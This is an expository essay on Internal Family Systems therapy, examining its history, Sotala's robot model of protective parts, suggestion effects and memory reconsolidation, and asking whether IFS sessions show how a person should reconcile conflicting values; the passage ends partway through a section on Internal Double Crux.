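# Internal Family Systems as a Model for Reconciling Conflicting Values

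## The therapy and the question asked of it

Internal Family Systems (IFS) is a psychotherapy that the American family therapist Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. Its practitioners regard the mind as a collection of "parts", semi-independent subpersonalities with their own feelings, beliefs and aims. They also hold that everyone has a "Self", a calm, curious and compassionate centre that is not a part. In a session, the therapist guides the client in speaking to the parts from the Self until conflicting parts reach an agreement.

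IFS was a niche method for most of its history but is now very popular. *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025) reports that Schwartz's training company went from about 500 trainees in 2017 to nearly 4,000 a year. IFS has also found readers outside the profession, some of whom write about reasoning and artificial intelligence and use it to explain why people fail to do what they think best. That use raises a question Schwartz did not set out to answer, which is whether a good IFS session also shows how a person ought to reconcile conflicting values.

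### From families to parts

The family therapists who trained Schwartz in the 1970s looked for the cause of a child's symptoms in the household. A daughter's illness might distract her parents from a failing marriage. The therapist should then work on the marriage and leave the daughter's inner life alone. Schwartz told Kseib (2021), in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, that in the early 1980s he set out to prove that the approach worked for bulimia, with 30 adolescents and their families.

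The treatment did not go as Schwartz had hoped. *The Origins of Internal Family Systems Therapy* (Schwartz and Sweezy, 2020) gives the example of a 23-year-old referred to as Quinn. Her parents had learned to deal with each other directly, and she had moved out, found a good job and made friends. According to the theory she was cured, but she kept bingeing and vomiting. Frustrated, Schwartz broke the rule of his school of therapy by asking her what went on inside her just before a binge. She described an argument among what she called "parts". One voice criticised everything about her, a second defended her by blaming her parents or the bulimia, a third was sad and helpless, and a fourth "took over" and made her binge. Other clients gave similar reports.

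Schwartz first tried to help clients overrule the troublesome voices. He sent them home to stand up to the inner critic, and they came back saying it had become more brutal. With a client named Roxanne, who cut herself, he spent two hours pressing the part behind the cutting to promise not to cut her for a week. She returned with a worse injury. Schwartz told the part that he gave up and, no longer trying to change it, asked why it did this. Speaking as the part, Roxanne answered that during childhood abuse it had taken her out of her body and held down a rage that would have put her in more danger, and that it believed it still had to. Schwartz concluded that even a destructive part is trying to protect the person and that force makes it fight harder, a premise IFS therapists still work from.

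The idea of the Self came from a smaller incident. A client named Cora was questioning a pessimistic voice that kept telling her she was hopeless. She reported that it wanted to keep her from taking risks and getting hurt, but she was too angry to care. Schwartz suspected that the anger belonged to another part, and had her ask it to "step back". Her manner changed at once, and she said calmly that she was grateful to the pessimist and sorry it had worked so hard alone. When Schwartz asked clients in this state who was speaking, they told him something like: "That's not a part like those other voices, that's who I really am."

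These are a founder's recollections, written long after the event, and the details vary a little between tellings. *The Larger Self* (2004), published in Psychotherapy Networker, describes the same exchange with a client called Diane. Schwartz says he knew no theory of the inner life at the time and tried the approach for several years before he believed in it. His account is a fair answer to the suspicion that he forced a doctrine on his clients, but a weaker one to the suspicion that his questions taught them, session by session, what replies he hoped for.

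In his 1995 book *Internal Family Systems Therapy*, Schwartz called the model "a synthesis of two paradigms" (quoted by McAllen), the plural mind and systems thinking. He had already met the idea of a plural mind in the work of the Gestalt therapist Fritz Perls, whose clients addressed an imagined "top-dog" or "underdog" in an empty chair. Schwartz, a family therapist, added systems thinking, which holds that when a therapist tries to change one member of a family, the others resist. He came to think that parts do the same. He had gone straight to some clients' most painful memories, and they left comforted but later reported a terrible migraine, a fever, even a car accident on the way home. He read these as retaliation by protective parts he had bypassed. A fever and a car accident are poor evidence of that, but the rule he drew is more sensible. He decided to ask the protective parts for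 permission first, just as a family therapist wins over wary parents before touching the thing they are guarding.

### One conflict in the terms of the model

Suppose Ruth wants a new job. She has found one she likes, and the deadline is in three weeks, but every evening she puts off applying.

A therapist trained in IFS would look first for an *exile*, a part that holds a painful memory and that the rest of the mind keeps out of awareness. Ruth's exile might date from the day a teacher read her worst essay aloud to the class, and might carry the belief that she is stupid. IFS calls such a belief or feeling a "burden". According to Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, even a fairly minor upset can create an exile if the child felt unable to handle it.

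A *manager* works in advance to keep anything from stirring up the exile. Ruth has one that makes her revise her CV every night, so nobody can turn her down. She may well have a second manager that calls her lazy for waiting, since Schwartz also counts most inner critics as managers. Both try to keep the same pain from surfacing, even though they push her in opposite directions.

A *firefighter* acts once the pain has broken through. One evening Ruth does open the form, reaches the box where she must explain why she is the best candidate, and feels the old shame. She watches videos until one in the morning to escape it. Drinking or a binge would serve the same purpose, and Schwartz describes firefighters as acting without regard for the damage. Managers and firefighters are both called *protectors*.

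In IFS, the *Self* is what remains when all of these parts step back. Ruth would notice it as curiosity about why she keeps delaying, when a minute earlier she had felt contempt for herself. Schwartz holds that everyone has a Self and that nothing can damage it.

This may not be the true explanation of Ruth's evenings. Sotala strongly suspects that much procrastination comes from overactive managers, but he cites no study. The form may simply be dull. Ruth may also be right to hesitate, because the new job may be worse than her current one.

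### How rationalist writers took it up

The rationalist community is a loose group of people, centered on the website LessWrong, who want to reason better, and many of them worry about advanced AI. IFS reached the community partly through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and motivation. In September 2018 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, took a CFAR class on Internal Double Crux, an exercise in which a person lets each side of an inner disagreement speak in turn. He liked the exercise, and it worked well where facts pointed in different directions. But on emotional questions, he and his friends kept running into things it could not quite handle. These reminded him of what people had been telling him about IFS, which he had looked up twice before and dismissed as nonsense.

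In November, Sotala (2018) published a first, short account, *Tentatively considering emotional stories (IFS and “getting into Self”)*. He found IFS useful for changing how one relates to a feeling. Someone who is angry at a friend can be *blended* with the anger and take it as fact that the friend is a horrible person. She can be partly blended, and know that she is having a reaction while still acting on it. Or she can be unblended, "in Self", and hear the anger as one part's story, which may or may not be true. Sotala found that he could walk into a party with the thought that everyone there might secretly hate him, without believing it or arguing with it, and that the fear weakened as nothing bad happened.

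In the longer post, published in January 2019, Sotala rebuilt the model starting from an imagined robot that learns to avoid catastrophes, so that readers who shared his first reaction could see why a mind might come to work this way. He argued only that something like IFS *could* be true, and noted that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for it.

In May 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what parts want*, a post that urges people to understand and empathise with parts whose concerns they would usually push aside. Ngo compares asking a part to "step back" to a marriage counsellor having each spouse speak in turn, and says he often has to ask his own intellectual part to make room. A year later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a more sceptical account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His *Book Review* covers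 a book by a veteran IFS therapist who believes that a few of the entities clients meet are literally demons, but it also explains ordinary IFS to newcomers. Alexander had tried most of the exercises in the manuals himself and "got nothing". Some IFS therapists objected to his description of clients in a dreamlike trance, and one said they never used anything of the kind. In *What Is Going On In IFS?*, published the same month, Alexander offered a working theory that IFS works differently for different people, who then describe it in the same words.

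### Why divided people are hard to extrapolate

*Value extrapolation* means working out what someone would value after learning more and reflecting well. People do it informally when they ask a friend whether she would still want something if she knew what it involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" applies the idea to all of humanity, as a goal for a powerful AI.

For a creature with one settled set of goals, the job is at least easy to describe: correct its beliefs, leave its goals alone, and see what it then prefers. People are not quite like that. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala (2019) calls treating a person as a single agent who acts on beliefs to reach goals a "leaky abstraction", meaning a simplification that fails to hide the details it should hide. He thinks many of LessWrong's founding posts go wrong by assuming that humans are agents (*Sequence on non-agent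 and multiagent models of mind*, 2019).

Suppose Ruth learns that the firm regularly hires people with her record. That removes one fear, which rested on a mistake, but her wish for security may still conflict with her wish for harder, more interesting work. Should extrapolation keep the wish for security as one of her values, or should good reflection dissolve it as a relic of that day in the classroom? Her ambitious side will call it a relic, but her cautious side can say the same of the ambition, which may come from wanting to prove the teacher wrong. A painful origin does not settle whether a motive is worth keeping. Schwartz traces his own drive to achieve to his father's contempt for his school reports, and he and Sweezy credit that drive with helping him through the early resistance to IFS.

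So the question of what Ruth would want on reflection has no definite answer until somebody says which side of her does the reflecting. IFS seems to offer a solution, because Schwartz says there is someone in Ruth who belongs to neither side. The general rule would be that a person should reconcile conflicting values by finding a standpoint distinct from all of them and letting it lead. This report calls that rule the *template claim*, because it takes the IFS session as a template for settling questions of value. The claim has two parts. The first is that such a standpoint exists and can be reached, and the second is that what a person decides from it has authority over the values that were in conflict. Someone could accept the first part and reject the second.

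Schwartz does not present the template claim as a theory of value, though he sometimes leans that way, as when he said in Spirituality & Health's *No Bad Parts with Dr. Richard C. Schwartz* that the Self brings "healing, harmony, and justice to parts and people". His clinical descriptions of what the Self does are also less clear than the rule. According to Schwartz and Sweezy, the Self "moderates" talks between hostile parts, as a *mediator* does, helping the parties reach their own agreement. But they also want parts to trust the Self's leadership, and InPsych's *Internal family systems therapy* (2022) likens the Self to the conductor of an orchestra, who tells the players when to start and stop. This role is closer to that of an *arbiter*, who stands above the parties and decides.

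Another reason the clinical cases are easier than many conflicts of value is that the opposing parts may share a goal. Schwartz and Sweezy report that polarised parts often make peace when they find that they both want to keep the client safe and have disagreed only about how. Some conflicts have no such shared goal. If the new job is in another city and Ruth's mother is ill, Ruth may want both to go and to stay, without either wish coming from an old injury.

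People are usually drawn to the template claim because IFS seems to work, but that reasoning treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is that the therapy helps people, which clinical trials can test. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that IFS needs much more research before the association could make a recommendation about its effectiveness for post-traumatic stress disorder.

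Another is that the IFS picture of the mind is true. Schwartz means it literally, and told Spirituality & Health that his clients were describing "real inner beings". He bases this on clients' reports and on the undamaged Self he kept finding in people with horrific childhoods. But a therapy can work even if its inventor is wrong about why. Alexander guesses in the Astral Codex Ten review that most good trauma therapies tell the patient that an old defence is no longer needed and add some device that makes the message sink in emotionally, and that talking to parts is one of several such devices. Sotala's experience also suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the picture being literally true. His parts feel to him more like "bodily sensations and shards of desire" than like persons, but he says the method works very well for him.

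The last claim is that the procedure yields values worth acting on, and neither a successful trial nor an accurate model of the mind would establish it. If Ruth is no longer ashamed after ten sessions, she might send the application, or she might peacefully decide to stay where she is. A clinical study would record the same improvement in both cases.

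## How protective parts keep a conflict going

Ruth has put off her application for many evenings. IFS therapists explain this kind of stuckness as a cycle. Her manager part keeps her away from the form, but the deadline keeps bringing her back to it. The old shame then comes up, and her firefighter part distracts her from it with videos. By the next evening she has less time left and a new reason to think she is stupid, so the form frightens her more.

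A second protector can make the conflict worse if the two become *polarised*, which is what IFS therapists call it when each grows more extreme in response to the other. Ruth's inner critic calls her lazy to get her to apply. The insult hurts her in the same way the teacher's mockery did, so she turns to the videos sooner, and the critic then attacks her for wasting another evening. Parents can fall into the same pattern when a father tightens the rules because the mother never enforces them, and she becomes more lenient because he is so harsh.

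If both protectors are only guarding against the same shame, the strength of each urge is a poor guide to how much Ruth cares about work or rest, because each urge has grown in response to the other. To Ruth, this may still feel like a conflict of values between ambition and comfort.

Many schools of therapy accept that a person can have contradictory feelings at the same time. IFS differs from them by sorting parts into vulnerable and protective ones, according to Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024) in *Internal Family Systems*. The explanation of Ruth's evenings depends on that sorting, so it matters whether anything besides clients' reports supports it.

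### Sotala's robot

When Sotala first read about exiles, he could not see why evolution would produce minds that split to guard themselves against a traumatic event, which he saw as only information reaching the brain. He designed his imaginary robot to answer that objection. He starts with a machine that learns by trial and error and adds one safety feature at a time, each for an ordinary engineering reason, until the design resembles the IFS model of the mind.

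A robot that learns by trial and error could be destroyed by a mistake, or it could narrowly escape harm, forget about it and do the same thing again. Sotala therefore gives the robot a permanent store of *danger states*, an idea he takes from Lipton and colleagues (2016). A danger state is a situation that has led to catastrophe before. If the catastrophe is a burnt finger, reaching towards the hot stove is a danger state. The designer has to choose how many of the preceding situations to store, because a robot that also stores "seeing the stove" may avoid kitchens altogether.

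Nobody can list every possible catastrophe in advance, so the robot has sensors for physical damage and low battery. When their combined signal passes a threshold, the robot stops whatever else it is doing to get away, and it saves a memory of the situation and of what came just before. Later it replays the memory to train a *fear model*, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly. The fear model has to generalise, because stoves in other kitchens can also burn the robot, but it may generalise crudely. Sotala compares it to Little Albert, an infant who came to fear furry things in general after researchers frightened him with a loud noise whenever he saw a laboratory rat. The stored memory and the alarm attached to it correspond to an exile. On this account, the robot keeps the memory separate so as never to lose it, whereas Schwartz holds that parts split off to protect the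 Self from damage.

The fear model reacts only once danger is near, which is too late for a threat that moves around, such as Sotala's mob of protesters who have lost their jobs to robots. Sotala therefore pairs each fear model with a *manager*, a subprogram that learns which actions would eventually trigger the fear model and blocks them. The fear model might learn to recognise the signs the protesters wear, while the manager learns to keep away from their headquarters. Sotala adapts this from Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans (2017), in whose system a "blocker" learns which actions a human overseer would forbid. He notes that the robot's managers could also keep enforcing a strict overseer's rules by predicting what the overseer would disapprove of. A child might acquire an inner critic in much the same way.

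If the alarm goes off despite the manager, a *firefighter* takes over. This subprogram's only task is to get the robot out of the danger zone fast.

All these subprograms have to share one body. Sotala borrows the solution from a neuroscience theory that describes consciousness as a "global workspace", which many brain systems can read but which holds only one item at a time. Each subprogram submits an item, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast, and votes for the same item add up. At every step, a lottery picks one item, with each item's chance proportional to its votes. An intention has to stay in the workspace for several steps before the robot moves.

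The robot also has a planner, which works out what would bring the most reward but has few votes. Finally, a narrator records the robot's actions as those of a single agent. The narrator has access only to the intentions and actions, not to which subprogram produced them.

This arrangement makes managers hard to notice. A manager can stop an action by voting for any alternative, so its work may look like forgetfulness or a lack of interest in something that seemed a good idea. The narrator then records that "Robby the Robot is forgetful sometimes". Managers can also form alliances without any information about their allies. If a curious subprogram keeps proposing to poke the stove, a manager may learn to vote for cooking dinner because that keeps the robot from poking the stove.

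### What the votes do

Sotala gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much each part's share of the votes matters. Suppose that Ruth's planner has 2 votes for working on the application, a manager has 6 for doing something else, and an intention must win three independent draws in a row to become action. The planner wins a single draw with probability 2/8, so its chance of winning three in a row is (2/8)³, or about 1.6%. If the manager has only 1 vote, the chance is (2/3)³, or about 30%. On average, Ruth would start working on the application after 84 draws in the first case and about 7 in the second.

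Her reasons for applying are equally good in both cases. She could try to strengthen them, but doubling the planner's votes to 4 raises the chance only to 6.4%. To reach 30% against a manager with 6 votes, the planner would need 12. This may help explain why IFS therapists spend much more time on what is blocking an action than on arguments for it. It also fits Sotala's reading of the Self as a state in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes.

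The same arithmetic can illustrate polarisation if we add an assumption that is not in Sotala's model, that each protector gains votes when the other does. The critic and the planner both favour applying, so their votes are added together.

| Planner | Critic | Avoiding manager | Chance that "apply" wins three draws in a row | Planner's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.6% | 25% |
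| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 3.7% | 11% |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 10 | 24 | 3.7% | 6% |

The critic helps at first, which may be why people are reluctant to give theirs up. After that, the chance of applying swings between the same two values while both protectors grow. The planner, the only one of the three that considers whether the job is any good, ends up with 6% of the votes.

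### Protectors that silence the alarm

The protectors' strength is a problem in this design, but a more serious one is that they can judge the robot's safety only by the fear model. A manager learns from whether the fear model stays inactive, and a firefighter from whether it becomes inactive again. Sotala describes the result as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people (or here, programs) aim at it directly.

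Just thinking about the protesters' headquarters may set off the fear model. A manager can prevent that by blocking the thought, but the robot then cannot think clearly about the place it most needs to plan for. A firefighter can calm the fear by turning the robot's attention to something absorbing, even if the robot is no safer.

Sotala follows one such failure through a morning. The robot is about to make breakfast when its fear of the stove drives it out of the kitchen. A firefighter calms the fear with pictures of beautiful naked robots. These take up so much time that the robot starts to fear failing to make breakfast, and a second firefighter responds with more pictures. With both firefighters voting for the pictures, other actions have little chance of winning. But by now the fear of the stove has faded, so the first firefighter switches off. The second is too weak to win alone, and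 the fear of failing sends the robot rushing back to the stove, where the first fear returns.

Every swing in the robot's behavior comes from an alarm or an attempt to quiet one, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that it loves pictures or can't decide whether it wants breakfast. Similarly, Ruth's video watching is evidence that something about the form distresses her and that videos help. It is only weak evidence that she values watching videos, and no evidence about whether she would be humiliated if she applied.

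The fault also helps explain why old fears last. Sotala thinks a person can take an event off the list of catastrophes by recalling it in detail and finding that she could now cope with it. Protectors prevent this recall. As an adult, Ruth could survive a rejection letter, but she never thinks about one long enough to find that out.

Sotala's robot answers his own objection by showing how ordinary learning, with a few sensible precautions, could produce something like exiles and protectors without a mind having to break. It is much weaker as evidence about people, because Sotala built it with IFS in view and presents it as a simplified story that need not match the brain in detail. It also leaves out what strikes newcomers most about IFS, that clients hold conversations with their parts, since nothing in the robot has a personality.

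### Agents or learned beliefs

Schwartz holds that parts exist before any therapy or trauma. He told Kseib that people are born with them and that all parts start out with valuable qualities before injuries force them into destructive roles. On this view, asking a protector what it wants is much like asking a person what they want.

Sotala takes a more moderate position in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), where he calls parts "more than just metaphorical" but less literal than the IFS books suggest. He believes that the brain contains subroutines that act on their own and that a person has to manage, but he doubts that they are complete minds. In the robot post, he suggested that parts can seem like people because the brain may represent them with the same machinery it uses to understand others. Some novelists find that their characters talk to them uninvited.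 When the producers of the radio programme *This American Life* asked people to personify their addictions, they answered readily, and one had already given the name Stan to the voice that told him to have another glass of wine.

Some readers of Sotala's post thought that even this account made parts too much like agents. They argued that we can't explain how a person pursues a goal by saying that she contains several smaller things that pursue goals. It would be simpler to say that Ruth has learned a rule. When someone is about to judge her work, she expects humiliation, and the expectation triggers an ancient reaction such as hiding. The rule survives because hiding brings relief within seconds, while the harm comes weeks later. Another rule, learned elsewhere, makes her scold herself. The two rules can work against each other for years even though neither involves a plan.

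The dispute is partly about words, because the robot's managers are themselves simple learners, but part of it can be tested. An agent that wanted to keep Ruth from being judged would adapt. If a friend filled in the form for her, it would find another way to protect her, and she might lose the friend's email or pick a fight with him. A learned rule would do nothing until its own trigger came up. People who think of a habit as an agent tend to expect more cunning from it than it has. Similarly, programmers debugging software have trouble seeing what the code does while they keep its intended purpose in mind.

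One argument for the agent picture is that it changes how people treat themselves. Someone who regards her procrastination as stupidity will try to suppress it, whereas someone who imagines an intelligent agent behind it may ask what it is for, and so discover the rule. But a person who attributes her behaviour to inner agents may also feel less in charge of it. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, takes a position between the two camps. He describes "stuck modes" of emotion, each a coherent bundle of reactions that is useful to picture as a person because it feels like a separate entity. A therapist may not need parts to be real in any stronger sense.

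Suppose Ruth's manager "says" it wants to keep her from being humiliated. If the manager is an agent, this is testimony about one of its goals. Someone who wants to know what Ruth values would then have to ask whether the testimony is honest, and why a goal held by a part of Ruth should count as one of Ruth's own. They would also need to know how much weight to give that goal. Counting parts would be a strange way to decide, because a client can often describe the same worry as one part or as three.

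If the manager is a learned rule, then the sentence is mainly a prediction phrased as a wish, and learning more should correct it if it is wrong. Ruth could find out how the firm treats the people it turns down. If her fear then disappeared, she need not have lost anything she values. But some of the fear might remain. Ruth would not dread humiliation unless she cared what other people thought of her, and she might still care however much she learned about the firm. The manager's report would then still be indirect evidence of something she values, but someone would first have to separate the prediction from the concern behind it.

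### Whether therapists find parts or create them

Both accounts assume that something was already there when the therapist asked. Scott Alexander gives reasons to doubt this in his review of *The Others Within Us*, by the IFS therapist Robert Falconer.

Alexander stresses that clients are supposed to discover their parts, not make them up. In his invented example, a woman looks inward for whatever keeps ruining her relationships and meets a snake called Sabby, who has been guarding her against heartbreak since her first break-up. She cannot decide for Sabby that it will stop, so she has to offer a bargain and find out whether Sabby accepts. Occasionally, though, a client meets something that says it is not part of her. Falconer calls this an "unattached burden" and believes it is a spirit that has entered from outside, often at a moment of terrible pain. He gives no figures, but Astral Codex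 Ten guesses that this happens in fewer than 1% of sessions.

Falconer's method begins with the therapist asking the entity directly whether it is part of the client. If it stalls, the therapist keeps asking, because Falconer believes that such entities almost always admit the truth under pressure. The therapist then reassures any parts that want to keep the entity and tries to persuade it to leave for a place of healing light. If it refuses, the client pictures herself casting it out.

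Alexander thinks people perceive their own minds largely as their culture and its authorities have taught them to. In the 1980s, he says, some psychologists began suggesting to traumatised patients that they might have multiple personalities, and many of the patients developed them. By his account, the diagnosis became much rarer once the profession told therapists to stop. He also notes that a suspicious number of the possessed clients in the book are IFS therapists, and that Falconer, who thinks about demons constantly, seems to have had dozens. Even the exorcisms fit local expectations. Many traditions describe days of shouting or beating, while Falconer's demons tend to leave after about an hour of kind words.

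Alexander relies on one book and his memory of psychiatric history, not measurements, and he does not conclude that parts are fake. He thinks that the mind is unitary in some ways and multiple in others, that people already differ in how divided they are, and that what a therapist tells them adds to the difference. But some clients' resistance to their therapists counts against suggestion alone as the explanation. The first therapists to encounter these "demons" had been trained to see them as wounded parts of the client and insisted on this, but some clients would not accept it. Alexander thinks these clients had found an impulse with no redeeming value by their own moral standards. If he is right, their refusal to accept it as part of themselves may be better evidence of what they value than anything the "demon" said.

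The ideas can do damage when a whole group adopts them. Alexander quotes a former member of Leverage, a research group in the San Francisco Bay Area that experimented with its own psychological techniques. She says she spent months in near-constant terror that other people had invaded her mind, and prayed for hours most nights to be rid of "demons" she thought she had caught from colleagues. Leverage was not practising standard IFS, so her story can't be used to judge the risks of an ordinary session. But it shows that people can come to experience such entities as real, and suffer from them, because those around them believe in them.

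One therapist quoted in Astral Codex Ten, who objected to Alexander's talk of trances, argued that putting clients into a suggestible state before they talk about their parts adds needless risk. Another objector described IFS as "80% Focusing and 20% roleplaying". Focusing is a technique in which people ask their bodily feelings questions and wait for an answer. The therapist pointed out that surprising answers also turn up in therapy that involves neither IFS nor a trance. For example, clients asked what they need right now sometimes find that they need to hide in the corner, an answer that embarrasses them and that they would not have chosen.

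That is a fair reply to the charge that clients make up their answers, since a person who did so would presumably invent more dignified ones. But an answer that surprises the client can still come from a film, a self-help book or the therapist's last question. The same therapist suggested that people differ in how much of the process they can observe. One man, asked about his procrastination, might see an imp appear fully formed. Another might notice himself thinking that procrastination is sneaky and imps are sneaky, so an imp will do. Alexander is like the second man. When he tries to answer too fast to feel that he is inventing, he gets random syllables, whatever he was last thinking about or, surprisingly often, a tiger. If both men are doing the same thing and only one can observe it, a part's vividness is not evidence that it existed beforehand.

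The criticism has since reached a much wider audience. In February 2026 the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that she had tried IFS, studied some of its assumptions and come away sceptical. She and Carl Erik Fisher, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, discussed how the therapy might help clients but also harm them "epistemically", meaning in their capacity to know things. Even a client who feels much better might leave with false beliefs about her own mind, or with less ability to tell a discovery from a suggestion.

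IFS can treat doubts about itself as parts to explore instead of objections to answer. When McAllen told Schwartz during their interview that she was sceptical of his approach, he asked her to focus on that scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. That may be kind to someone who is frightened of therapy. But her scepticism was also a claim about the evidence, and she could explore the feeling for an hour without learning whether the claim was true. A client who learns to treat every doubt as a nervous protector loses one way of noticing the therapist's mistakes.

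IFS therapists also expect every part to mean well, and according to Alexander they insist on this as hard as they can when a client resists it. This weakens a part's report as evidence, because an answer supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. Suppose 95% of clients whose delay is protective report a protective motive, and after enough questioning 90% of the others do too. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then move only from 50% to about 51% on hearing that Ruth's manager wants to protect her. These percentages are invented, but any procedure that nearly always produces the same kind of answer will have this problem.

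An answer that nobody was leading her towards would be more useful. Suppose Ruth's manager part, when asked what it fears, brings up her colleagues instead of the teacher. Ruth then remembers that she has lunch with them every day, turned down a transfer two years ago to stay on their team, and has been dreading the goodbye. She can check all of this without deciding what a part is, and it would be a reason to stay even if the manager turned out to be a figure of speech.

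## How a session moves the parts towards agreement

An IFS therapist would treat Ruth's nightly delay as the work of a protector rather than start by arguing with her about whether to apply. The therapist would stay away from the painful memory behind the delay until the protectors agreed. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) divides the treatment into two phases: *unblending*, in which the client learns to see each part as only a part, and *unburdening*, in which she goes back to the memory that the protectors have been guarding.

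### The eight steps

A session can start from any thought, feeling or bodily sensation, which IFS therapists call a "trailhead". Ruth closes her eyes, imagines the form on her screen, notices her shoulders tightening and feels an urge to go over her CV again. The therapist suggests that the urge comes from a part and asks her to keep her attention on it.

Then the therapist asks Ruth how she feels towards that part, and she says she is sick of it. Ally and colleagues call the client's attitude a diagnostic signal. Curiosity or compassion would suggest that the Self is present, whereas irritation suggests that another part has answered, in this case probably the critic that calls her lazy.

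The therapist therefore has Ruth ask the critic to step back. If that fails, she can picture it as a figure across the room, draw it, or choose an object at home to stand for it. Sotala, who takes these methods from the IFS manual *Self-Therapy*, thinks the picture works as a label, so that Ruth hears "you never finish anything" as the critic's opinion and can respond as she would to another person. The therapist keeps asking how she feels towards the manager until she is mostly curious about it. Sotala thinks Ruth has to unblend from every part with a strong opinion, because any of them could flood her mind with alarm and stop the session.

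Now Ruth asks the manager what it fears would happen if she sent the form. She waits, and the answer comes to her that somebody would read it and laugh.

Often the part deflects with a joke or a sudden interest in the theory of IFS. Ngo recommends asking what it is trying to avoid by not answering and what would make it feel safer. He warns against reassuring it or arguing with it. He thinks parts get defensive because admitting a fear gives the opposing part something to use against them. For example, once Ruth knows she is afraid that a stranger will laugh at her, her critic can call her a coward as well as lazy.

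Next, Ruth needs the manager's permission to continue. Suppose it worries that she will remember the classroom, feel as bad as she did on the night of the videos, and be useless for days. She can promise to stop as soon as it objects. If it still refuses, the therapist is supposed to accept that and go back to asking about its fears, because Schwartz's early clients got worse when he tried to force the matter.

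With the manager's permission, Ruth turns to the exile. She remembers the lesson, this time as an adult watching a girl of eleven, and asks the girl what it was like. IFS therapists call this *witnessing*. Ally and colleagues describe the whole phase as imaginal exposure under the client's control, meaning that the client revisits the memory in her imagination and sets the pace. Ruth then shows the girl that the lesson is over and that she has grown into someone who can cope with a bad review.

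In the unburdening, the exile gives up the belief it has carried. Ruth might picture the girl tearing up the essay and letting go of the idea that she is stupid. Finally she returns to the manager, lets it see that the girl is all right, and asks what it would rather do now. Perhaps it will check the CV just once, for spelling mistakes.

If the session succeeds, Ruth will be able to think about the form without dread, but she will still have to work out whether the job is any good, because none of these eight steps covers that.

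Asking how someone feels towards a part can also push a harsh judgement aside before anyone checks whether it is true, as when Schwartz turned McAllen's scepticism into material for therapy. Ruth may be right that her perfectionism has wasted a lot of her colleagues' time, even if she sounds irritated. An IFS therapist would fairly answer that the critical part will get its own turn later, but by then Ruth will already feel compassion for the perfectionism it criticises.

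### How a fear could change in an armchair

Ngo claims that people can resolve inner conflicts by finding the fears that drive them and then providing evidence that the feared events won't happen. His simplest example is exposure therapy for phobias. Someone afraid of dogs spends time near a friendly one and learns that it is much less dangerous than she believed.

Ruth, however, has been sitting with her eyes shut, nowhere near the firm, so it isn't obvious where any new evidence would come from. Sotala suggests an answer when he explains why it helps to tell a trusted friend about something shameful. Shame includes a prediction that people who knew the secret would turn away, and a friend who hears it and stays is evidence against that prediction. Sotala thinks that in IFS the client's own mind can take the friend's place as the sympathetic listener.

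Ruth told her therapist about the essay, and the therapist did not laugh. That is real evidence against the belief that everyone who sees her worst work will despise her. It is weak evidence about how the firm would react, because Ruth pays the therapist to listen, whereas the firm would be paying her.

Ngo thinks such evidence works by *reconsolidating* the memories that caused the fear. According to the theory of memory reconsolidation, recalling a memory can make it unstable for a limited time, after which the brain has to store it again and may store it in a changed form. For the memory to change, the person also has to expect what happened last time and experience something different. Lane, Nadel and Greenberg (2015) proposed in *The integrated memory model* that this process explains change in many kinds of therapy, from behavioural to psychodynamic.

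The idea has solid support in rats, where a drug given just after recall can weaken a learned fear. The evidence in people is less consistent. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) describes research in which people recalled a fear before *extinction*, where the frightening cue appears repeatedly and nothing bad follows. Recalling the fear ten minutes before extinction reduced it for at least a year, but recalling it six hours before did not. A meta-analysis cited in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019) found that extinction soon after recall prevented the fear's return better than ordinary extinction, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

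Other results are less encouraging. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat an experiment from their own laboratory. They gave people propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, straight after a recall that included one surprise. A day later they found no sign that the drug had disrupted the memory, although other features of the data made the result hard to interpret. Propranolol trials in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder have had mixed results, according to *Mapping memory at scale* (2026).

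Natalie Schroyens, Tom Beckers and Laura Luyten raise a more basic objection, summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *A reconsideration of reconsolidation*. When a fear fades after recall, the person may have formed a second memory that competes with the old one. Researchers tend to infer instead that the old memory has changed, but most of the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

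The difference could matter to Ruth. If her memory of the classroom has changed, the fear should stay away. If she has only gained a competing memory, the fear may come back at a job interview, where she would be under stress and far from the place where she had therapy. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention* (2025) notes that fear may return under either condition after ordinary exposure treatment.

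So reconsolidation is a plausible but unproven account of what happens in an IFS session. Even if it is correct, it explains how a fear changes, not whether it should. Under the theory, new information must be surprising to change a fear, but it doesn't have to be true. If the firm really does humiliate the people it turns down, a warm and surprising session could rid Ruth of an accurate fear.

### Internal Double Crux, a debate without a Self

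Internal Double Crux, the CFAR exercise that led Sotala to IFS, is meant to reconcile two sides of a person on a sheet of paper, without involving the Self. The chapter *Internal Double Crux* in Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants both to go running and to stay on the couch watching Netflix.

She draws a dot for each side and gives it a name that side would accept. "Go running" and "laze around" won't work, because nobody who wanted to stay on the couch would call it lazing around. She starts with whichever side feels more urgent and, speaking for it, writes down one important thing that the other side doesn't understand. Then she switches sides and has to find some truth in what she just wrote before adding a single point in reply, for example that it has been a rough week. She keeps alternating until the disagreement dissolves or turns out to be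 about something else. If it is about something else, as often happens, she starts a new sheet with new names.

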